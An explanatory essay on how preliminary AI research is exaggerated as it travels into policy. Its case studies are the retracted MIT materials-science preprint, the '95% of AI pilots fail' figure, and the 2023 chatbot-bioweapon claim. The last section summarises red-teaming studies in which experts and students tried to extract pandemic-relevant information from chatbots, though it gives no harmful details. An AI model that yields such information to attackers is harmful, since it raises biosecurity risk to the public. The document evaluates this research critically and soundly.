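# How preliminary AI studies get amplified in policy debate, and how to guard against it

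## What a preliminary study is: the MIT materials-science paper

A preliminary study is research whose findings no independent person has yet checked or repeated. It can be a recent online draft, a company's trial of its own product, or an article in a respected journal. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) produces many such studies, partly because the tools change faster than anyone can test them. Legislators, regulators and central bankers who make decisions about AI often have little else to go on, so it is normal for them to use preliminary work. The problem is amplification, which happens when people repeat a finding in speeches, briefings and hearings with more confidence, or a wider scope, than the study supports.

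A paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went from first release to public disavowal in about six months, and in that time it reached the US Congress and the European Central Bank. Most of the terms needed to judge a research claim come up in its story.

### What the paper reported

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about a large American company that gave its laboratory scientists an AI tool. The tool, trained on the composition and properties of known materials, generated recipes for new compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to test. Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. According to the paper, output rose by 81%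 among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

The paper was a preprint, a research paper that its author posts publicly before peer review (economists often say "working paper"). In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who criticise it and advise whether to reject it, accept it or ask for changes. They normally judge the manuscript without visiting the laboratory or collecting the data again. Toner-Rodgers had submitted his paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's leading journals, but no journal had published it.

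As described, the design was strong. If a company gives a new tool to whoever asks for it, the keenest and perhaps the best scientists will ask first, and their later success may owe nothing to the tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool by chance, so that the groups with and without it are alike on average in everything else. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company randomly assigned teams to three waves, starting in May 2022, with teams still waiting for the tool serving as the comparison group for those that already had it. Readers cannot tell from such a description whether the experiment took place.

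The 44% is an effect estimate, the best single figure for how much difference the tool made. Chance affects any such estimate, since one group may happen to contain more people who are about to have a good year. Statisticians therefore add a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. The interval usually runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the same trial were run many times. An appendix table in the paper has an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105, which gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.40. That interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Yet the table marks the result as significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance would produce such a result less than once in a hundred tries if there were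 no effect. The correct figure is about six in a hundred. On its own, the error suggests only carelessness, but a reader could have found it with a calculator.

### How it spread

Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Wall Street Journal, November 2025), trace the paper's rise from a lunchtime talk in June 2024 to a seminar at the National Bureau of Economic Research that November, the same month someone cited it in testimony to Congress. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called the work "fantastic", and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Neither had an obvious reason to want the result, since Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gap between workers and Acemoglu doubted that it would do much for productivity. The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered the findings, according to Futurism.

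The first of the two official documents was *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (27 March 2025), a two-page briefing from the Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff brief members of Congress. It covered three studies. In two of them, on software developers and customer support agents, AI helped the less experienced workers most. In the third, the MIT paper, it helped the strongest scientists most. Elizabeth Weber Handwerker, who wrote the briefing, thought the difference probably came from the tools, and she stressed how much remained unknown. She gave the 44% without a confidence interval and did not mention that the paper had yet to pass peer review.

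Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, opened a conference in Frankfurt with a speech titled *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). She said early studies had shown the largest gains for lower-skilled workers, but newer work on scientific research, running a business and investing told "a different story". Her evidence on scientific research was Toner-Rodgers's paper, cited in footnote 15. From the findings in all three areas, she concluded that labour market inequality was likely to increase.

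Both documents cited the paper as evidence that AI may favour people who are already good at their jobs. Lagarde also cited two other studies for this point, but Handwerker cited no others, so the contrast between studies in her briefing depended entirely on one preprint.

Neither of them had a meta-analysis to consult, which statistically combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A meta-analysis might not have protected them, because someone who invents data can make it look precise enough to get a heavy weight. A second hazard is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not. All three studies in the congressional briefing found gains. That may be because the tools work, but a company that sees no change from a tool has little reason to let an economist write about it, and nobody can tell from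 the published studies alone how many such companies there are.

### How it came apart

Around the end of 2024 the paper reached Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. The tool seemed to him too good for 2022. He also knew of only two American materials companies that employed that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success quiet. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu, who looked into it and took the matter to MIT's committee on discipline in February.

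Handwerker's briefing and Lagarde's speech both appeared more than six weeks after the two economists had reported their doubts, but the review was confidential, so neither writer could have known about them. Toner-Rodgers was still presenting the work at a workshop in March.

In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), released on 16 May, MIT declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It informed the journal and asked arXiv, the repository that held the preprint, to mark the paper as withdrawn, because the author had not made that request himself. Acemoglu and Autor added that people should stop relying on the findings. Citing student privacy law, MIT did not disclose what its review had found, so the official record does not call the study an invention. But Dugan and Lahart reported that Corning and 3M both denied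 running such an experiment or sharing data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Two drafts from 2024 also give different numbers of teams of scientists, 421 in April and 221 in September.

Ben Shindel, who trained in materials science, lists the paper's warning signs in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on his blog The BS Detector. He found it odd that a company would run a randomised trial on more than a thousand of its own researchers and then give the results to one first-year student. Every result was clean and in the expected direction, which is rare in real workplaces. The paper also used a single score to measure how novel the new materials were, across metals, polymers and other classes that do not share a scale. Shindel was writing with hindsight, and admits that he read only the press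 coverage when the paper first appeared. He guesses that peer review would have let it through, because its weakest parts were the materials science and the journal's reviewers would have been economists. According to the author's website, the journal had already invited a revised version.

The surest check on a study is replication, which means testing the same claim on new data, preferably by other people. No outsider could attempt a close replication while the company was unnamed and the tool was private. The check that worked was an email from one outsider who knew the industry.

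Corrections were uneven. The Congressional Research Service issued an update dated the same day as MIT's statement, with the study removed and a note explaining why. A congressional aide who read the briefing in April would have thought the evidence on who gains from AI was divided, but by June the briefing showed two studies that agreed. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had presented the experiment as fact, kept its text and added an asterisk to every mention. The European Central Bank's page for Lagarde's speech still had the footnote in July 2026, with no correction. In January 2026, IDEAS, an index economists use to find papers, still showed Toner-Rodgers's abstract without a warning.

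### Where research enters lawmaking

Studies can reach policymakers through testimony, research briefings and central bankers' speeches, among other routes. Hearings are the most visible of these. Witnesses submit written statements that often cite studies. Hammond (2025), in *The State of U.S. Science and Technology*, quoted a *Nature* article on slowing scientific progress to a U.S. House committee. Members can also put documents into the record. At the House hearing *Shaping Tomorrow* in September 2025, a congressman submitted Google's own article about its coding agent, AlphaEvolve. At another House hearing, a manufacturers' association's report on AI in factories entered the record by unanimous consent, which means that no member objected and is not a judgment of the report's quality.

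Government agencies collect written comments and recommendations from outside groups while they work on rules and strategies. These groups often reuse the same material elsewhere. Isler (2026), for instance, repeated to a House committee what the witness's organisation had already recommended to the White House science office. Research services, such as those of Congress and the European Parliament, summarise studies for members who will never read the originals.

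Think tanks publish policy papers with their own summaries of the science, such as Ball's *The Future of Materials Science* (2025), which covers AI and new materials. Companies do too. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind essay for people who make science policy, linked to the Toner-Rodgers preprint the month it came out. Legislators' staff also write reports, sometimes with evidence that doesn't come from a study. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2025) includes a table of ChatGPT's predictions of how many jobs AI will replace over ten years, including 3,310,372 in fast food and at counters. The caption discloses the source, but people who copy a number from the table can easily leave the caption out.

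### Unchecked does not mean wrong

A preprint can be sound, and publication in a journal does not guarantee that a study is. The customer support study in the congressional briefing, *Generative AI at Work*, began as a working paper in 2023 and later passed peer review at *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which also had Toner-Rodgers's manuscript. Anyone who waited for peer review before considering it would have ignored a sound study for about two years.

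Specialists can also dispute a claim that has passed peer review. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on GNoME, a system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and the company's blog referred to millions of new materials. According to Ball, two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, went through the results and found that many of the compounds were radioactive and unlikely to be useful, while many others looked like trivial variations on known ones. They had yet to find a strikingly novel compound, and they regarded the results as a list of proposals. The calculations may well have been sound. The dispute was over what to call the output, and that description is the part a policy paper is likely to repeat.

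Peer review is one check among several, so a reader should ask which checks a finding has passed and what each could have caught. Readers should take the same care when a study collapses. MIT's statement removed one reason to believe that AI makes scientists more productive, but it is not evidence of the opposite, and there is other evidence on the question. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 41 million research papers in which scientists who used AI were more productive and advanced faster in their careers. The scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may already have been more productive.

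## How a finding changes between the paper and the hearing

Toner-Rodgers's paper got into a congressional briefing while it was still a preprint. Nobody has counted how often preprints reach policymakers across government, but researchers have now counted how often they appear in the written comments that organisations send to US federal agencies.

### How much preliminary work reaches regulators

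When a federal agency plans a rule, it generally has to publish the proposal, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Agencies also ask for information before they have a rule in mind. The notice and comments are kept in a file called a docket. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what commenters cited in 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies.

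The researchers started with 13,698 comments. They dropped more than 10,000 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with form letters and extra attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, then matched the research articles against scholarly databases to see whether each had passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted. In a check against comments marked by hand, about four in five of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. The percentages below are therefore less exact than their decimals suggest.

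Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Many commenters cited the same ones, so there were 921 distinct preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later passed peer review. By an earlier estimate, up to 66% of computer science preprints eventually do, and the gap may close as the newer ones go through review at journals and conferences.

That share of preprints is high by the standards of other policy fields. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, studied the science that congressional committees and ideological think tanks cited on all subjects up to 2021. Fewer than 2% of the papers cited by only one party's committees were preprints. The AI figure is more than twenty times as high, though the comparison is rough because most of their data predate the AI boom and include fields where preprints used to be rare.

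Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a result from Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne (2025), who found that preprint citation in what Tran and colleagues call "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Tran and colleagues describe the two rates as nearly identical, but they are probably shares of different things. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, an earlier paper by Suh, Bang and Han (2025) on the same ten years, searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted how many of the results cited any arXiv preprint. For the United States the share rose from 2.8% to 37.8%. If Suh and Byrne counted the same way, as seems likely, their 40% is the share of academic articles that cite at least one preprint, even if it is only one of eighty references. The search may also catch purely technical papers, because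 in machine learning "policy" means the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Scholars who write about AI policy clearly use preprints far more than they did ten years ago. The figures don't show how often governments cite them, although Suh and colleagues do name some federal documents that have, including the government's main framework for managing AI risk.

### Who is citing them

Many scholars worry about information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that only they have the means to produce. Tran and colleagues found little support for this in the comments. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, which mostly cited websites. The share of preprints in the research cited ranged from 26% for trade associations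 to 51% for civil society groups, but these differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation between individual organisations.

Just over half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research articles, 64.1% of those citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and with so few citations, the confidence interval for businesses runs from 55% to 72%. Still, a regulator who follows a company's citation to its own research will, about two times in three, find a paper that had not passed peer review when the company cited it.

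The study doesn't record why a source was cited, so a preprint that a commenter quoted in order to attack it counts the same as one quoted in support. Websites were the most cited type of source, and some may hold company reports that work much like preprints. The researchers also could not measure any effect on the final rules. Finding little capture in comments does not show whether it happens through companies' other channels, such as lobbying and testimony.

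Even in this paper, a finding changed between the results and the discussion. According to the discussion, business commenters "most often refer to their own research". But only 15.6% of the research articles businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. Someone who read only the discussion would repeat the opposite of what the researchers found. This happened within a few pages, and no one had a motive to change the finding. Between a paper and a committee hearing, more people summarise the finding, and some of them do have a motive.

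### Qualifiers drop out

A qualifier is wording that limits a claim, such as "may", "in one company" or "with the tools of early 2025". Each person who summarises a finding has less space than the last, and qualifiers are the easiest thing to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped that AI tools would one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as his first example. Leach argues that senators often spoke this way, as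 though the witnesses' hopes were established facts.

Leach supports this with passages she considers representative and doesn't count how often it happened, and Blumenthal may not have had Altman's words in mind. Her description of the witnesses is also uncertain, because she writes in one place that ten of sixteen participants came from industry and in another that 21 people testified. Ten of 21 would be less than half. Her examples do show how little evidence the discussion relied on. Altman was describing an ambition, with no study behind it that a senator could have checked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the subcommittee that he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI at \$14 quadrillion or more, and according to Leach he did not explain how he reached that figure.

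Witnesses who do cite studies can also drop the qualifiers. In June 2026 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave the Senate Banking Committee a review of the research on AI and work, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). He is more careful than most, explaining how most of the studies worked and how many people took part, and reporting results that point in different directions. In one study, a randomised trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. The developers expected AI to save them time, but it made them 19% slower. Rinehart calls the trial "much more limited" than the others, then concludes that it "makes clear that AI has real limits", above all for the most skilled workers.

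The trial alone doesn't support the conclusion that AI helps skilled people less than unskilled ones, because everyone in it was experienced. It also tested the tools of early 2025, and Rinehart was speaking more than a year later in a field that changes quickly. He mentions early 2025 in his statement only in a footnote, as part of the paper's title.

Testimony can keep a finding's hedge but leave out what kind of study supports it. At the House's *Shaping Tomorrow* hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told members that "research indicates AI may accelerate some breakthroughs", including new drugs (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*). The word "may" is properly cautious, but the footnote cites a single preprint, which describes software for scheduling the work of automated laboratories. A member who hears "research indicates" will probably imagine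 a body of studies that measured how fast new drugs arrive.

### The denominator changes

A percentage is a share of some group, the denominator. If the group changes but the number doesn't, the claim changes, and readers rarely notice because the number looks familiar. The best-known recent AI example is the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail.

Four people connected with NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents, published the report *The GenAI Divide* in the summer of 2025. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), who later went through it in detail, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed another 153 people. They asked about custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for one specific task, as opposed to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of all the organisations, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful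 use. A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months.

The 95% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that had never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded, which is 5% of the total. The report itself misdescribed the figure as a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), the Fortune article that made the claim famous, quoted that phrase and added several versions of its own.

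| Where the wording appears | What the 95% or 5% is a share of | What the successful 5% achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The survey results, according to Wiblin | All organisations, including the 80% that ran no pilot | A custom tool in use, with a marked and sustained effect within six months |
| The report's text, quoted by Estrada | "Enterprise AI solutions" | They did not fail |
| Estrada's article, near the top | AI pilot programmes | "Rapid revenue acceleration" |
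| Estrada's article, further down | Companies in the dataset | Their use of AI did not fall short |
| The headline | Generative AI pilots at companies | They did not fail |

The definition of success also changed. A pilot that saved a company money without raising its revenue could count as a success under the survey's definition but would fail under the one near the top of the article. Estrada also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed. Wiblin points out that the report has 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and says Fortune never corrected the numbers.

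The evidence for the corrected figure is weak too. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would mean two or three companies. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all organisations runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten gives an interval from roughly 7% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether most pilots fail. Wiblin acknowledges the uncertainty, but three companies are too few to support his presenting the quarter as impressive or his claim that the report's findings point "in roughly the opposite direction" from the headline.

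The denominator changes in his own summary. According to the episode's written introduction, "over 90% of staff at all surveyed companies" regularly used tools like ChatGPT. In the episode, he says that staff regularly used them at more than 90% of the companies, which would be true even if only a few people at each company did.

Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review all repeated the 95% figure, and Wiblin thinks it contributed to a fall in American technology shares. No legislator is known to have cited it in a hearing, though that may only mean nobody has searched the transcripts. Similar figures do appear in testimony. Turner Lee wrote in a statement to members that "one report shows 92% of companies have plans to increase their investment" in AI. Turner Lee names the consultancy McKinsey as the source in a footnote but doesn't say which companies it surveyed.

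### The university's name stands in for its authority

Fortune's headline began with "MIT report". BigDATAwire, a trade publication, wrote that some critics thought the study overstated its case, but it also treated the university as the author, writing that "MIT frames the divide through four patterns". Wiblin admits he also called the paper "the MIT study" and took it more seriously for that reason.

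Two of the report's four authors worked at MIT, one as a professor and one as a postdoctoral researcher. The others were a product manager at Microsoft and the founder of a start-up. By Wiblin's account, all four were working on AI agents, which the report recommends as the remedy for failing projects, and it did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. No journal had reviewed it. When the Fortune article spread, journalists could not download the report because the link led to a form for requesting a copy.

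Universities do not normally check what their staff and students release, so a university's name on a working paper or project report usually shows only where some of the authors work. A few months earlier, Toner-Rodgers's preprint had gained credibility from readers who treated MIT's name as an endorsement, until MIT took the unusual step of disowning it.

The word "academic" can also lend authority. At a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, Jack Cable, who runs Corridor, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, told members that according to "the academic benchmark BaxBench" about a third of the code from the best models has security or correctness problems. In his next sentence, he said that 13% of code changes have security vulnerabilities, according to Corridor's internal data. Later he said that Corridor's customers saw 60% fewer vulnerabilities when they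 gave the AI specific security instructions, and that academic studies had "similarly" found that such instructions help. Cable was open about which numbers were Corridor's own, but those numbers are unpublished, and the two error rates measure different things in different units. The academic studies may support his general point that instructions help without supporting the 60% figure. A member taking notes could easily write down all three numbers as research findings.

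### Press releases

Exaggeration often starts before any journalist is involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014), the classic study from medicine, compared 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011 with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. The researchers judged that 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect, and 36% of those on animal research went further in applying the findings to humans. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did so too, compared with 17% when it didn't.

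That study could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some topics may lead everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, then ran a randomised trial with nine press offices, suggesting wording that matched the strength of the evidence. Press officers often ignored the suggestions, which weakened the result, but headlines tended to follow the more careful wording when releases used it. The careful releases got about as much coverage as the others. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for press officers, because it suggests they can be accurate without losing much coverage.

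Both studies are about health, and AI research reaches the public somewhat differently. Technology companies often release a preprint and an announcement together, without going through a journal first. Suh and colleagues point out that companies post preprints partly for speed and partly to shape public opinion and attract staff. The dispute over what to call GNoME's crystals was partly about the company's announcement.

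### Advocates choose

A witness can describe studies accurately and still mislead a committee by choosing them selectively. Furnas and colleagues give the best evidence of how widespread this is, though their data cover every policy area, not just AI. They linked about 240,000 documents from congressional committees and 121 left- and right-leaning think tanks to the scientific papers the documents cited. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides.

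People often quote that figure of about 5% without its context. Most papers appear in only one policy document, so they can't have been cited by both parties. The researchers calculated that the overlap would be only 12% to 13% if party made no difference. The fair comparison is therefore about 5% against 12%, which is a large gap but much smaller than 5% against 100%. Among papers that committees had cited at least twice, the two parties shared 31%, compared with the 59% expected by chance.

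Their data include, for example, papers on the minimum wage from the Urban Institute, on the left, and the Employment Policies Institute, on the right. The Urban Institute paper cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the other cited almost only research on how it affects employment. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both, so each could support its position without misquoting anything.

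AI appears to be worse than average in this respect. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the overlap between the papers each side cites in computer science was only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. They also found that the papers both sides cite are older and less likely to be preprints. This fits the idea that agreement on a body of evidence takes time, and most of the evidence on AI has not had that time. When a question has only a few early studies and they disagree, advocates can find one that supports their position.

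Some advocates rely on their own organization's publications. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, testified at the same hearing as Cable. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) has ten footnotes, all of which lead to Google publications. Google sees attacks that outsiders don't, so on some points there may have been nothing else to cite. But a staff member who followed all ten would have found no one outside the company who had checked her claims.

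## Tracing a claim back to its source

An aide who checked Sandra Joyce's ten footnotes would at least have arrived at a document each time. Many claims in hearings have no footnote, or have one that leads to a news story about somebody else's claim. Tracing means working backwards from the sentence a witness spoke to the people who collected the data, in this order:

1. Write down the exact claim, who made it and when. The trace fails here if nobody can produce the sentence, or if its defenders reword it whenever someone questions it.
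2. Follow the citations to the first document whose authors report their own data. Some trails end in an opinion, go round in a circle, or stop at data that outsiders can't see.
3. Put the claim beside the matching sentence in that document. Compare the people or companies, the outcome, the date and the degree of certainty. Often one of the four has changed, as the denominator did in the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.
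4. Count the independent datasets behind all the citations. A long row of footnotes may lead to one small study.
5. Look for corrections, a withdrawal, a newer version and later studies. People go on repeating claims that the original authors have revised or that better studies have overtaken.
6. If no source turns up, ask the person who made the claim. The bad sign is an answer that names no study, or names one that nobody may read.

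Tracing the 2023 claim that chatbots make bioterrorism easier takes all six steps. The danger is serious, and many of those who warned about it hedged, so the case also shows how a weak chain of citations can form without anyone lying.

### Writing the claim down

In July 2023, US senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. In their announcement, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2023), they mentioned "increasing warnings" that AI might help people make biological weapons, but did not identify who had issued the warnings.

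A week later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that current AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. In September Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, made a stronger claim to a different subcommittee. "Existing AI is already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks," he said (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023, *Advanced Technology*).

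Amodei's main claim was a forecast and Alstott's was about the present, so evidence for one may not support the other. Alstott's sentence also doesn't compare chatbots with other sources, such as textbooks, that can assist an attacker too. Uplift is what matters for policy, meaning how much further someone gets with a chatbot than with a search engine and a library. Amodei did address this by talking about steps that require knowledge people can't find on Google or in textbooks.

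### Finding the data

The first public experiment on the question came out as a preprint in June 2023, but press coverage made it hard to find. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* credited the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", probably because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A search for a study from the University of Cambridge would have found nothing. An article on the Heinrich Böll Foundation's website, *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, reported that students had shown they could design a pandemic in an hour, and that they had written the study themselves.

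*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long exercise in an MIT class. Students and instructors with no scientific background worked in three groups of three or four, using GPT-4 and several other chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what the groups reported learning at the end. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, conceived the study and drafted the paper.

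There was no control group doing the same task without chatbots. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell what they got from the chatbots and what they got from the web. In the methods section, near the end, Soice and colleagues call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say they did not keep the detailed records a rigorous experiment would need. They published because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning.

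### Comparing the sentences

Twenty months later, the exercise appeared in a press release about one of the bills, which the senators had reintroduced. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), the Office of Senator Ted Budd described the exercise as a study "conducted by students".

| | Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Office of Senator Ted Budd, February 2025 |
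|---|---|---|
| People | 9 to 12 non-scientists in one class | "People without laboratory training" |
| Outcome | What three groups said they had learned in an hour, with no laboratory work | Help to "develop" viruses |
| Date | Chatbots available by June 2023 | None given |
| Certainty | A classroom exercise that "suggests" a risk | The study "found" it |

All four have changed. Budd's office seems to have adapted the sentence from the paper's summary, in which AI "threatens to allow" untrained people to obtain dangerous viruses. In the release, the office presented that possible risk as a finding.

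Some of the change had already happened inside the paper. In the abstract, Soice and colleagues conclude that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have identified such agents. Several pages later they write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attribute this mostly to gaps in public knowledge of pandemic viruses, and less to weaknesses in the chatbots. Readers can weigh that argument, but three groups of students could not have tested it. A staff member with ten minutes will read the abstract and perhaps the summary, so the most useful habit at this step is to read the methods section first.

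### Counting the datasets

Policy papers were citing the exercise within months. One of the most substantial was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, meaning to release for anyone to download and modify. They described biological weapons as one of the dangers and supported the point with a series of citations that looks like a body of research.

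Five of those citations lead to three pieces of evidence. One is the classroom exercise. Another is *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview that contains no experiment and relies on the classroom exercise for one of its four arguments about chatbots. Two more, a post on Anthropic's website and a newspaper article about Amodei's testimony, go back to the same testing by Anthropic. The fifth is OpenAI's account of its own tests of GPT-4, which describes what testers got from the model but doesn't measure how they would have done without it.

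Anthropic's testing was the most extensive of the three, but outsiders know the least about it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful information out of the company's model. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that the effect was "likely small today" but growing. It withheld the details as "highly sensitive". Although this conclusion compares the model with the internet, the company lists directly measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it would like to run.

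Seger and colleagues quote "likely small today" in one section. A few pages later, they write that the same testing "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks", without repeating that qualification. Someone who read only the later page would get a different impression of the result.

They also mention one of the Markey and Budd bills as a sign that lawmakers were beginning to take the threat seriously. The senators had introduced it because of the warnings, so a quick reader could treat the bill and the warnings as support for each other. Aides should watch for this circular support, because official documents look like strong sources but often contain no evidence of their own.

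### An audit of the footnotes, and the replies

In late 2023 a pseudonymous blogger traced all the biosecurity citations in the paper by Seger and colleagues and published the results. The blogger tested whether the evidence showed that chatbots provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether it showed that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the main obstacles are materials, equipment and laboratory skill, a better source of information changes little. None of the public evidence passed either test. The blogger concluded that the paper greatly overstated the evidence, and also suspected the organisation that had funded much of the research of getting the answer it wanted.

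Many of the people who replied agreed about the evidence but disagreed about what followed from it. The strongest objection was that Seger and colleagues had written mainly about future models. They said that current models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, and added in a footnote that they were not calling existing models too risky to release. The blogger conceded having paid too little attention to this, but replied that the paper describes future dangers while recommending immediate policy steps.

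Another reply came from a co-author of a follow-up experiment by Esvelt's group, who accepted that the study did not show that current open models add to the risk, and that including a group using only Google would have made it much more rigorous. The co-author still thought future models would add to the risk, because a chatbot can act as a cheap expert tutor, which a search engine can't. The proposed mechanism is reasonable, but the claim is a prediction that neither experiment tested.

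Someone who worked in biosecurity objected that some of the evidence may be dangerous to publish, so experts can be right for reasons they can't show. The blogger answered that anyone who uses secret evidence to call for laws has to be especially careful about the public evidence. Researchers can also withhold what the testers learned, which is the dangerous part of such a study, and publish the rest. The number of testers, the comparison group and the scoring method are usually harmless, and RAND and OpenAI published that kind of information about similar studies the following year.

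The documents support the blogger's count of the evidence, but not the suggestion that Seger and colleagues wanted to ban the open models of 2023.

### Checking what came later

Important claims can change between versions of a paper. The follow-up study, by Gopal and colleagues, used a downloadable model that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. After critics pointed out that this training might have supplied the dangerous knowledge, the researchers posted a revised version in November 2023 stating that the training had made essentially no difference. According to the audit, they reported no test comparing the model with and without it.

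*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public evidence and compared the classroom exercise with three better-designed studies, which, unlike the exercise, included a comparison to the internet. In RAND's study, 45 people planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and the plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI's study of 100 participants also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, and added that getting information is only an early stage in a long process.

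The same checks apply to reassuring papers. Peppin and colleagues state above their table that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but in the table they list the significance for Claude 3 as unclear. They also describe the MIT participants as undergraduates, which Soice and colleagues never say. These errors are small and don't change the conclusion. The table also lists one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, for three of the four studies. This matters more for step four, because studies that share a contractor are not fully independent of each other.

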